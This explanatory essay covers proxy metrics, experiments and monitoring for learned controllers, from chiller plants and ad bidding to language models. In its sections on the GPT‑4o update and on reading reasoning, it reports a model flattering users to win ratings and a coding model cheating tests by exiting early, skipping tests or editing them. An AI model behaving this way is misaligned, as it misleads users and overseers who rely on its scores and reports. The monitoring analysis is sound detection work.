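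An invented example shows why sorting hours by weather matters. Suppose the old rules use 200 kW in mild hours and 400 kW in hot ones, while the learned controller uses 170 kW and 380 kW. It then saves 30 kW (15 per cent) in mild hours and 20 kW (5 per cent) in hot ones. If by chance 70 per cent of its hours are mild, compared with half of the old rules' hours, it averages 233 kW against their 300 kW, an apparent saving of 22 per cent. Mild hours make up 60 per cent of the total. In that mix of weather, the old rules would average 280 kW and the learned controller would use 26 kW less, a true saving of about 9 per cent.

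The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It met the limits on the sensor readings about as often as the old rules did. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials began, which made them harder to beat. Luo and colleagues reasonably expect larger savings at an average plant, though some of those savings might come from tuning the old rules alone.

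This is good evidence that the whole package worked at those two sites in those months, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed. The controller kept learning during the trial while engineers changed its software and constraints, so each result is an average over many versions. Measuring the value of one change would have required alternating two learned controllers that differed only in that change, for long enough to cover a range of weather. Luo and colleagues considered this infeasible in the time they had.

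Three months of alternation gives each controller only about 45 days. Successive hours on the same day have similar weather and occupancy, so thousands of readings provide much less evidence than the same number of independent readings would. The design also misses any effect that lasts more than two hours after a handover. If one controller wore out the pumps faster, for example, both would later run the plant with worn pumps, and the comparison would show no difference.

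The energy figure covers the chiller plant but not the building's fans. A controller could save energy at the plant by supplying slightly warmer water, but the fans might then use more energy to keep the rooms cool. The limits on water temperature leave little room for this, but a meter for the whole building would show whether it happens. The plant's energy use is both the controller's proxy and the score in the experiment, so the experiment cannot reveal effects that the plant's meter does not measure.

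### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

In the cooling trials, the score and the true outcome were close, so the shared measure probably did little harm. The harm can be greater when they are further apart, as in OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

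The combined model then went through four kinds of check. Automated tests with fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. Safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The new model also did well in an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. This test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

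The fourth check was the opinion of experienced staff who talked to the model at length. Some felt that something was slightly wrong with its tone and style, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, yet none of the tests required for release measured either. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the staff's vague unease.

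The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions one experiment in which the withdrawn model applauded acute psychotic episodes.

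The A/B test compared the two models fairly, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was badly randomised or too small, but it relied partly on the kind of rating that the new model had learned to obtain. If flattery raises the share of approving ratings from 60 to 63 per cent, an experiment with a million users will measure that increase more precisely than one with ten thousand, but neither will show whether the advice was good. Random assignment removes differences between the groups of users, but it cannot correct an error in the score that affects both the training and the test.

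A better experiment would have used a score that flattery could not raise. OpenAI could have had specialists judge the advice without knowing which model wrote it, or asked users weeks later how a decision had turned out. Such measures are slow and expensive, and users' later answers may also be biased, because someone who enjoyed the flattery may still remember the advice fondly. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's first response, a promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That measure is closer to the true outcome than an immediate rating, but it still relies on the opinions of users who were flattered.

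OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and will let behavioural problems block a release even if the A/B results look good. It also plans pre-release trials in which volunteers give direct feedback. These steps give more weight to evidence that doesn't come from the reward. The company has not published the A/B results or a later experiment with an independent score, so outsiders cannot check how large the harm was or how well the new tests would have caught it.

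### Short-term substitutes for slow outcomes

Many operators cannot wait for the true outcome even if they know how to measure it. A streaming service may want to know whether a new recommendation system will keep subscribers for a year, but it tests thousands of changes and needs most answers within weeks. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index for such cases. It combines several early results into a single prediction of the long-term outcome.

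The method has two steps. First, the operator takes older data in which both the early results S and the final outcome Y are known, and fits a model

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

where X stands for characteristics of the users, such as their age or country. The expression on the right is the average final outcome among users with those early results and characteristics. The operator then runs a short experiment and calculates h for every user in it. The average of h in the treated group minus the average in the control group is the estimate of the long-term effect.

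This works only if the change affects the final outcome entirely through the early results, so that two users with the same S and X have the same expected outcome whether or not they received the change. The statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions of this kind in 1989 for clinical trials in which doctors wanted to replace patient survival with something quicker to measure. The relation between the early results and the final outcome must also be causal in the older data, and it must still hold in the new experiment.

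If these assumptions fail, the index can get even the direction of the effect wrong, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose 80 per cent of subscribers who visit in their first week stay for a year, and 40 per cent of the others do. Half of new subscribers visit that week, so 60 per cent of all new subscribers stay. The company then starts sending daily reminders, which raise the share who visit from 50 to 60 per cent, so the index predicts that 64 per cent will stay.

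That prediction assumes that the visit itself keeps people subscribed. But keen customers may simply be more likely both to visit early and to stay, and a reminder may not make anyone keener. In that case the extra visits change nothing, and 60 per cent stay as before. If the reminders also annoy people and make everyone a tenth less likely to stay, the share who stay falls to 54 per cent. A larger short experiment would still show only the increase in early visits.

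Netflix has published the largest test of the surrogate index on past experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms from 200 experiments that had run for at least 63 days. The index used only the first 14 days of data on a measure to predict that measure's daily average over 63 days. It led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95 per cent of the time.

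This agreement overstates how well the index predicts 63-day effects. About 79 per cent of the variants had no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed 79 per cent of the time. Some agreement is also automatic because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The reported agreement also looks slightly high. If, as the paper reports, 13.5 per cent of the index's readings were significant, compared with 21 per cent of the 63-day readings, the two could have agreed at most 92.5 per cent of the time.

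Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 per cent also showed a significant gain at 63 days, and none showed a significant loss. Netflix would have missed 35 per cent of the variants with a significant gain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for this by running about 50 per cent more experiments, which two-week tests would easily allow. Their calculation assumes that extra experiments cost little and that Netflix has enough good ideas to test.

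Netflix has also used past experiments to choose between proxies. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its researchers took 123 earlier tests and estimated how much several rules for deciding what to launch would have improved the long-term measure. One rule used a new combination of short-term measures, which the company adopted because of the rule's results. In related work, *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing proxy is and looks for groups of users for whom it fails.

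Comparing early and late effects across experiments needs care because chance affects both together. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will do better on both. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that this is easy to demonstrate by randomly shuffling the labels of treated and untreated users. Shuffling removes any real effect, yet groups with higher short-term results still tend to have higher long-term ones. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

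Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that the effect of a change rarely switches direction between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest substitute, the short-run value of the long-term measure itself. These views are useful evidence because the participants had seen many unpublished experiments. But companies run few long experiments and usually stop any experiment with very bad early results, so the participants had seen little of how such changes turn out later.

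The known reversals often involve the quality of what users see. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of the signals that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of users' feeds. After a month, the affected users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another, Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications. Time on the site fell at first but after a year was higher than in the comparison group. The Netflix tests ended at 63 days, so they could not have detected a reversal that took this long.

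Like clickbait, flattery gets an immediate response that people may later regret, so quick measures are likely to be least reliable for the kind of harm GPT‑4o did. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may face the same problem of predicting long-term effects, but their examples come from older kinds of service.

Fitting the index to records of ordinary use is also risky, because active users differ from others in ways the records do not show. Pandora, a music service, compared several such methods with a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements it played. The methods were often wrong about the long-term effect, and sometimes about its direction. An index also tends to give a narrower margin of error than direct measurement, because it leaves out the variation in the final outcome that early results cannot predict. The margin accounts only for chance, so it does not include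 errors caused by a false assumption. The workshop's participants therefore preferred to fit an index to past experiments where possible, though few companies have enough long experiments to do so.

Even a well-tested index may fail once people or controllers start to act on it. One participant described a team that finds a strong relation between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends every user a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity on day 7, but they were absent from the data that showed the relation. A learned controller with the index as its reward would continually search for such shortcuts and might find ones that no engineer could recognise. Past experiments cannot test for these shortcuts, so the operator has to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old system for as long as the true outcome takes to appear.

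## Monitoring behaviour when the outcome is not yet known

An experiment gives the best evidence about a controller, but its result may take months, and the controller keeps acting in the meantime. Tests such as CUSUM also have to wait when they track the true outcome. A monitor is a person, test or model that watches the controller and raises an alarm. It can give an earlier warning if it examines what the controller does, or how it chooses, instead of the outcome. It then needs a different standard of good behaviour, and it fails when that standard is wrong or incomplete.

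| Method | Input | Output | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted policy | The actions of both policies in the same situations | A distance between them | Better behaviour is also different behaviour |
| Model unit tests | The controller's model and the effects that experts expect | An error for each expected effect | Effects that nobody listed, or that experts got wrong |
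| Evaluator stress tests | The proxy and pairs of cases that should score the same | The difference in score | Weaknesses that nobody thought of testing |
| Reading reasoning or activations | The controller's written reasoning or internal numbers | A judgement or a score | Reasoning that leaves out the real cause, or activations unlike the labelled examples |

### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

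Most operators have an older controller whose results they consider acceptable. Pan and colleagues tested whether such a controller can help detect bad ones, using the traffic and COVID simulations in which larger networks had exploited flawed proxies. For each of five tasks, they chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the trusted policy. They trained networks of other sizes, and one author labelled each as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward. After they dropped the unclear cases, 10 to 23 policies remained per task. They then tested whether detectors could distinguish the acceptable policies from the problematic ones without access to the true reward.

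Each detector compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each possible action. One measure was the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

H = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of action i under the two policies. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy brakes 10 per cent of the time and the new one 40 per cent, H is about 0.07. Two detectors averaged a distance over all the steps of a simulated run, one using Hellinger and the other a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A third took the range of the Hellinger distance, the gap between its largest and smallest values in the run.

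The table gives the chance that a detector ranked a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
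| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and an operator would not know in advance which detector suited its own task. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make only 21 pairs, so ranking one pair differently changes the score by almost five percentage points.

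Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of problems that raise an alarm). All three detectors had a best F1 score of 0.824 on the first task. Raising an alarm for every policy would have given the same score, because precision would have been 0.7 and recall 1.

How much a policy differs from the old one is only loosely related to how bad it is. In the cooling trials, the learned controller sometimes made the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rules did. The cooling towers used more power as a result, but the chillers saved more than the towers added. A detector based on distance from the old rules would have flagged this improvement.

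The comparison can still help an engineer decide what to examine. When Luo and colleagues compared their learned controller with the old rules, they several times found that the old rules had taken an action the controller would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The constraints were at fault in those cases, and the engineers relaxed them with Trane's help. They could not have learned this from a score, so they had to look at the individual choices and ask why they differed.

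### Testing the model's response to its inputs

The cooling engineers' unit tests change one setting and compare the predicted effect with the one expected from knowledge of how the plant works. The engineers can use these tests to reject a model before it controls anything.

The expected effects came from specialists and past records. For example, to see how the number of chillers affects energy use, the engineers compared power use in similar weather, such as hours when the wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity, was between 55°F and 60°F. They plotted power against load separately for one chiller and for two. In a single test, they could then take a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, raise or lower the setting by half a degree, and compare the model's predicted change in energy use with the change in the records.

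The engineers eventually generated more tests than they could read, so they combined them:

score = average over relationships r of [ average over recorded moments of |predicted change − expected change| / normᵣ ].

The divisor normᵣ puts relationships with different units on a common scale. It was usually the standard deviation of the expected change, but for energy use the engineers chose a constant by hand, because most of the variation came from the weather. This choice affects which model ranks first, because doubling the constant makes errors about energy count half as much against a model.

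The method fails if the expectations are wrong. Past records could support some expected effects much better than others, because the old rules had seldom varied most settings. A specialist might also overlook a side effect. For example, someone who remembered that colder condenser water uses more power at the cooling towers, but forgot that it reduces power use at the chillers, would write a test that rejects the better model.

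Changing one setting at a time also leaves combinations untested. With 12 settings there are 66 pairs, and the model may predict the effect of each setting correctly but get the combined effect of two wrong. A controller that compares up to 100,000 combinations at each step has many chances to find such an error.

### Stressing the evaluator

An operator can apply the same idea to the proxy itself with an evaluator stress test, which changes something that should not affect the score and checks whether the score changes.

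Suppose training raises the average score of a model's answers from 6.0 to 6.9. An editor then removes every compliment to the user from the old and new answers without changing the advice, and the edited answers score 5.9 and 6.1. The gain has shrunk from 0.9 points to 0.2, so most of the apparent improvement was flattery. The editor can run this test without knowing whether the advice was good. An advertiser can run a similar test by making one test purchase and loading the confirmation page twice. If the system records two conversions, the proxy can rise without a sale.

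The test only works for weaknesses that someone already suspects. OpenAI could have run it on compliments before the GPT‑4o update, because its staff had discussed flattery as a risk. Editing can also remove something useful along with the irrelevant feature, so people should check a sample of the pairs to confirm that the two versions deserve the same score.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent for a system of six detectors. These figures are easy to misread as evidence for stress tests because the paper's January 2026 revision is titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The 2025 version contains no stress test, so its figures are evidence about the six detectors only.

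Those detectors monitored controllers as they learned in 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3 per cent involved reward hacking. The other 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, and the paper counts each of these as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors' own classifications cannot establish their accuracy, so they calculate precision and recall from the expert labels alone.

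The two detectors for the most common kinds of hacking, which made up 71 per cent of the cases the experts found, need the true reward. One learns the usual ratio of proxy to true reward from normal episodes and raises an alarm when the ratio departs from it. The other tracks the correlation between the two rewards over 50 steps and raises an alarm when it falls by more than 0.5. A simulation can supply the true reward at every step, but an operator usually cannot obtain it while the controller is in use. An operator who could would have little need for a detector, because they could compare the two rewards directly.

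The other four detectors can run without the true reward. They look for odd patterns in the reward, unusual sequences of three actions, impossibly good scores and changes to the code that calculates the reward. Removing either of the two detectors that need the true reward lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, but the paper gives no result with both removed. One of the comparison methods may be a better guide for an operator. It is a network that learns to reproduce normal sequences of situations, actions and rewards, and flags any sequence it reproduces poorly. Its precision was 72 per cent and its recall was 67 per cent.

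The six detectors are therefore most useful before release, in a simulator with a known true reward. Shihab and colleagues list the need for a well-defined true objective as a limitation, and warn that results may be better in simulation than in production. The paper also gives two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for what seems to be the same overall measure of accuracy, which is another reason to treat its decimals with caution.

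### Reading reasoning and activations

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read the reasoning as well as watch the actions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which OpenAI published in March 2025. They followed one of the company's most advanced models while it was learning to write software. The model earned its reward when its code passed a set of automated tests. It found two ways to pass without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

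The monitor was GPT‑4o, an older and weaker model, instructed to look for such cheating. One version received only the monitored model's actions and final output, while the other also received its reasoning.

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both | 60% | 95% |
| Approximate precision | 81% | 77% |

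Reading the reasoning cut the share of cases the monitor missed from 40 to 5 per cent. The monitor worked during training, and engineers used its alarms to fix the faults that made cheating possible. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. It also detected less common tricks, such as code that read the expected answers from the test files.

These recall figures cover only the two tricks that had become widespread, because the researchers could find every instance of them afterwards by searching for particular strings of code. Nobody knows how many rarer tricks the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues report that they came across few, but they had not looked systematically. The precision figures are also rough, because an alarm about any other kind of cheating counts as false even if it was correct.

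Written reasoning can also omit what led to an action. Baker and colleagues argue that it contains useful evidence but leave open how complete it is. Models have become much more capable since that experiment, so an operator should measure recall on its own model instead of assuming 95 per cent.

Activations provide evidence even when a model writes no reasoning. They are the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate, for example, whether a model is being deceptive. The simplest kind calculates

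score = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to examples that people have labelled as deceptive or honest. A high score raises an alarm. The probe can fail if real deception differs from the labelled examples, or if it has picked up something that merely accompanied deception in them, such as a topic. It also needs access to the inside of the network. OpenAI has that for its own models, while an advertiser does not have it for Smart Bidding. The cooling engineers had a simpler internal signal in the disagreement among their networks, which shows where the model is unsure but not where all the networks share the same mistake.

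A monitor can become less reliable when it is used as a training target. The paper *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against a language-model monitor sometimes degraded a separate deception probe, and training against the probe sometimes degraded the language-model monitor.

### How many alarms are correct

A monitor that detects most harmful actions can still produce mostly false alarms if such actions are rare. Suppose a controller takes 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The monitor detects 80 per cent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 80 of the 100 harmful actions but flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, about 14 per cent, are correct.

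In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

| Harmful share of actions | Correct alarms, with d = 80% and f = 5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

Precision measured where failures are common is a poor guide to precision where they are rare. In the study by Shihab and colleagues, more than a fifth of the labelled episodes involved hacking. A precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent therefore imply a false alarm rate of about 6 per cent. If only 1 per cent of episodes involved hacking, about 12 per cent of the same detectors' alarms would be correct. OpenAI's precision figures were also measured when the two tricks affected nearly all the training tasks.

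Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. If 1 per cent of actions are harmful, and a monitor detects 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of harmless actions, about 14 per cent of its alarms are correct. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 17 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate to about 0.8 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent.

A second monitor can check the alarms of the first. If it has the same two rates and its errors are independent, it confirms 64 of the 80 correct alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. However, the pair detects only 64 per cent of harmful actions. Independence is also a strong assumption, because two language models that read the same reasoning will often make the same mistake. A probe and a unit test are less likely to do so.

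Even when most individual alarms are false, the number of alarms can show that harmful actions have become more common. If the share of harmful actions rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the monitor should raise about 725 alarms per 10,000 actions instead of 575. The rise would be obvious, because chance variation has a standard deviation of about 23 if the actions are independent. An operator watching many actions can therefore chart the alarm rate and investigate a sample of alarms when the rate rises, rather than stop the controller over a single alarm.

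### Failures that averages hide

The alarm rate, like most figures that describe monitors and controllers, is an average, and an average can look acceptable while one part of the system fails badly. OpenAI's monitor that was given only the model's actions had an overall recall of 60 per cent, but it caught only two-fifths of the cases in which the model ended the program early, compared with four-fifths of those in which it skipped tests. An operator worried about early exits would learn little from the combined figure.

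The unit-test score in the cooling project has the same weakness. Suppose the score is the average error across 30 relationships. One model has an error of 0.1 on 29 of them and 2.0 on the last, an average of 0.163. Another has an error of 0.17 on all 30. The first model has the better score, but it is entirely wrong about one setting. A controller that searches for the lowest predicted energy use is likely to exploit that error. Luo and colleagues also checked individual relationships, such as the effect of the condenser water pumps. An operator can avoid the problem by limiting the error on each important relationship as well as the average.

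Averaging over time causes a similar problem. Suppose one traffic policy differs from the trusted one by 0.05 at every step of a 200-step run. Another differs by 0.02 at most steps but by 0.8 during five steps in which it blocks a road. Their average distances are 0.05 and 0.04, so the policy that blocks the road looks more normal. The range (the largest distance minus the smallest) is 0 for the first policy and 0.78 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as more abnormal. This may be why the range did much better than the average on the COVID task in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. They did not test this explanation. The range did worse on three of the other four tasks, so replacing the average with the range does not reliably improve detection.

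A building's temperature can also be averaged across zones. If 39 zones are at 22°C and a clinic is at 28°C, the average is 22.2°C. An operator would normally set a separate limit for the clinic. With a bidder or a language model, it is harder to predict which group of users or searches will get poor results, so many operators break the results down by group and look for the worst.

Searching many groups for high failure rates produces false discoveries. Suppose a controller fails in 5 per cent of cases in every group, and the operator reviews 20 cases from each of 50 groups. The chance that at least one group shows four or more failures, a rate of 20 per cent or higher, is about 55 per cent. The operator should therefore decide in advance which groups could suffer serious harm and collect enough cases from each. A bad result in any other group is a reason to gather fresh cases from that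 group before changing the controller.

### Recalibrating the monitor

A monitor's error rates are specific to the conditions under which they were measured. Baker and colleagues saw them change in a second experiment, in which a less advanced model could edit the tests used to grade it. The recall of a GPT‑4o monitor that read only the model's reasoning approached 100 per cent as training went on, although nobody had changed the monitor. Cheating had become easier to detect because the intention to cheat appeared more openly in the model's reasoning. If the reasoning became less open, recall would fall, again with no change to the monitor to signal it.

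The detection rate also depends on the mix of failures. The monitor with access only to actions detects 76 per cent of the cheating when nine-tenths of it consists of skipping tests, but 44 per cent when nine-tenths consists of ending the program early.

To see how drift can affect an alarm threshold, suppose a monitor's scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5 per cent of harmless actions. Scores for harmful actions have the same spread but a mean of 2.49, so the same threshold catches 80 per cent of them. One action in a hundred is harmful. The operator then updates the controller, and the scores shift in one of three ways.

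| Change in scores | False alarm rate | Detection | Alarms per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 575 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 91% | about 1,340 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 1.6% | 63% | about 220 |
| Only the harmful scores fall, to a mean of 1.0 | 5% | 26% | about 520 |

When all scores rise, the reviewers notice the extra work. When all scores fall, alarms drop by more than half, so the operator may think the controller has improved even though the number of harmful actions is the same. In both cases, moving the threshold by the same 0.5 restores the original error rates. In the last case, the number of alarms hardly changes, but the monitor misses about three-quarters of the harmful actions. No threshold can restore 80 per cent detection at 5 per cent false alarms, because harmful and harmless actions have become harder to tell apart. The operator needs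 a different monitor, or the same one retrained on new examples.

The data for recalibration have to include actions that raised no alarm. Reviewing alarms shows how many are false but not what the monitor missed. In the original conditions, about one in 470 actions without an alarm is harmful, so a random review of 500 such actions would find one on average. After the fall to 26 per cent detection, it would find about four. Such reviews take a lot of work and can reveal only large drops in detection. A less laborious check is to feed the monitor known failures, such as recorded cases of cheating or a deliberately wrong sensor reading, and count how many it detects. This measures detection only for the kinds of failure that the operator already knows.

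A monitor that adjusts its own threshold so that 5 per cent of recent actions always raise an alarm is also risky, because the threshold rises as harmful actions become more common. If 10 per cent of the controller's actions become harmful, the threshold in the worked example rises from 1.645 to about 2.6, and the share of harmful actions it detects falls from 80 to 46 per cent. The operator can prevent this by setting the threshold from actions that people have checked and found harmless.

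## How fast and how strongly to recalibrate

When an experiment, a drift test or a monitor shows that a controller is off target, the operator has to decide how much of the error to correct and how long to wait before the next correction. The correction gain, k, is the fraction of an observed error that one recalibration removes. Removing the whole error at once is risky because part of any observed error is chance, the measurement may be weeks old when it arrives, and the correction may change the data that the operator will use to judge it.

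### Correcting chance errors

Consider a process that does not drift. In each period the operator observes y = s + n, where s is the distance between the current setting and the right one, and n is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The operator cannot separate the two, so it moves the setting by −ky. The new setting error is

s′ = s − k(s + n) = (1 − k)s − kn.

Since n is independent of s, the variances of the two terms add. After many corrections the variance V of the setting error stops changing, so V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k). The next observation also contains fresh noise, and its variance is therefore

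σ² + kσ²/(2 − k) = 2σ²/(2 − k).

Leaving the process alone gives a variance of σ². Correcting a fifth of each observed error raises the variance by 11 per cent, correcting half raises it by a third, and correcting the whole error doubles it. A full correction leaves the process with an error of −n, where n is the noise in the last observation, so the next result is the difference between two independent noise values.

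W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to managers, used a funnel to demonstrate this. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, describes the procedure. Someone drops a marble through a funnel towards a target, measures its landing point z relative to the target, and follows one of four rules before the next drop:

1. Leave the funnel where it is.
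2. Move the funnel by −z from its current position.
3. Move the funnel to the position −z, measured from the target.
4. Move the funnel to the spot where the marble landed.

Rule 2 corrects for the full error after each drop, which doubles the variance. Rules 3 and 4 are worse because each drop adds another σ², so by the hundredth drop the marble's standard deviation is ten times its starting value. Under rule 3 the marble swings from side to side in widening arcs, and under rule 4 it wanders away. When Olsen runs the experiment with a toy dart gun, some students always advise the shooter to aim left after a dart lands on the right.

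Deming called such changes tampering. One of the Deming Institute's examples is a manager who alters a quota to match current output, which is rule 4. An advertiser does the same if it sets each month's target cost per sale to the previous month's actual cost. With 150 sales a month, chance alone gives the monthly cost per sale a standard deviation of about 8 per cent. If costs follow the target, after a year the target's drift from its starting point will have a standard deviation of about 28 per cent, even if the market has not changed.

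A small gain k has much the same effect as averaging. The variance of the setting, kσ²/(2 − k), equals σ²/m, the variance of an average of m results, when k = 2/(m + 1). Correcting 40 per cent of the observed error every week therefore leaves the setting as uncertain as one full correction based on a four-week average would. Correcting 20 per cent a week is equivalent to using a nine-week average.

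### Corrections based on old results

Delay makes strong corrections more dangerous, even without noise. Let e(t) be the setting error in period t, and suppose results arrive d periods late. Then

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t − d).

The errors die out only if

0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1)).

*The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this condition to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976) and to a later paper by Kuruklis.

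The case d = 1 shows where the limit comes from. Substituting e(t) = λᵗ gives λ² − λ + k = 0. If k is at most 1/4, both values of λ are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error fades without oscillating. Above 1/4, they become a complex pair and the error oscillates. Their product is k, so each has size √k, and the oscillation shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above it.

An operator will usually want to avoid both oscillation and divergence. For d ≥ 1, the highest gain that avoids both is dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹. Berezansky and Braverman (2009) restate this condition in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*.

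| Delay in correction periods, d | Errors die out for k below | No oscillation for k up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The delay is measured in correction periods, so an advertiser with a seven-day delay is in the bottom row if they adjust the target daily, but in the second row if they adjust it weekly. For long delays the first limit is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest gain the operator can use.

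Real delays vary, and operators do not always correct by the same fraction. Berezansky and Braverman prove that the error still shrinks exponentially if the delay never exceeds d, the gain never exceeds the no-oscillation limit for d, and the corrections do not fade away. This lower limit is therefore a safer guide than the upper one, whose formula assumes a constant delay and gain.

Matsunaga extends the upper limit to two settings that the operator corrects together. The limit falls if part of each correction is applied to the wrong setting. With a delay of one period, misdirection equivalent to a 30-degree rotation lowers the limit from 1 to 0.68.

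Delay also amplifies noise. With d = 1, the same kind of calculation as before gives a setting variance of

σ² × k(1 + k) / ((1 − k)(2 + k)).

At a gain of 0.5, the error variance is 0.6σ², compared with 0.33σ² without the delay. At 0.9 it is 5.9σ², so an operator near the upper limit would see large swings even though the system is still formally stable.

### Spacing changes to a bidding target

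An advertiser wants to pay $40 per sale but is paying $48. Sales take three weeks to appear in its reports. For simplicity, the example assumes that lowering the target by $1 lowers the true cost per sale by $1, with no random variation. The table compares three ways of correcting the error.

| Week | Correct half the reported error every week | Correct a tenth every week | Correct half every four weeks |
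|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $48.00 | $48.00 | $48.00 |
| 2 | $40.00 | $46.40 | $44.00 |
| 4 | $32.00 | $44.80 | $44.00 |
| 6 | $30.00 | $43.44 | $42.00 |
| 8 | $36.00 | $42.40 | $42.00 |
| 10 | $46.00 | $41.65 | $41.00 |
| 12 | $52.00 | $41.12 | $41.00 |

In the first column, the cost is exactly right by week 2, but the reports still cover sales from before the first change, so the advertiser keeps cutting its bids. By week 6 it is bidding far too little and losing customers, and by week 12 it is paying more than when it started. The gain of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.45 for a delay of three periods, and later swings are even larger.

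The other two methods reach about $41 in the same time. The four-weekly method needs three changes, compared with 12 for the weekly one, because it makes each change only after the effect of the last is visible. Since the delay doesn't extend past one correction period, any gain up to 1 avoids oscillation.

For large changes, Google recommends moving the target in several steps, with its usual wait of at least two to three conversion cycles after each. The first cycle allows for the delay before sales come in, and the others reduce noise by adding data. After six weeks, an advertiser with 35 sales a week and a three-week delay would have complete results for three weeks, or about 105 sales, with a margin of error of 19 per cent. After nine weeks it would have 210 sales and a margin of about 14 per cent. An $8 overrun on a $40 target is 20 per cent, so it would barely stand out from chance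 after two cycles.

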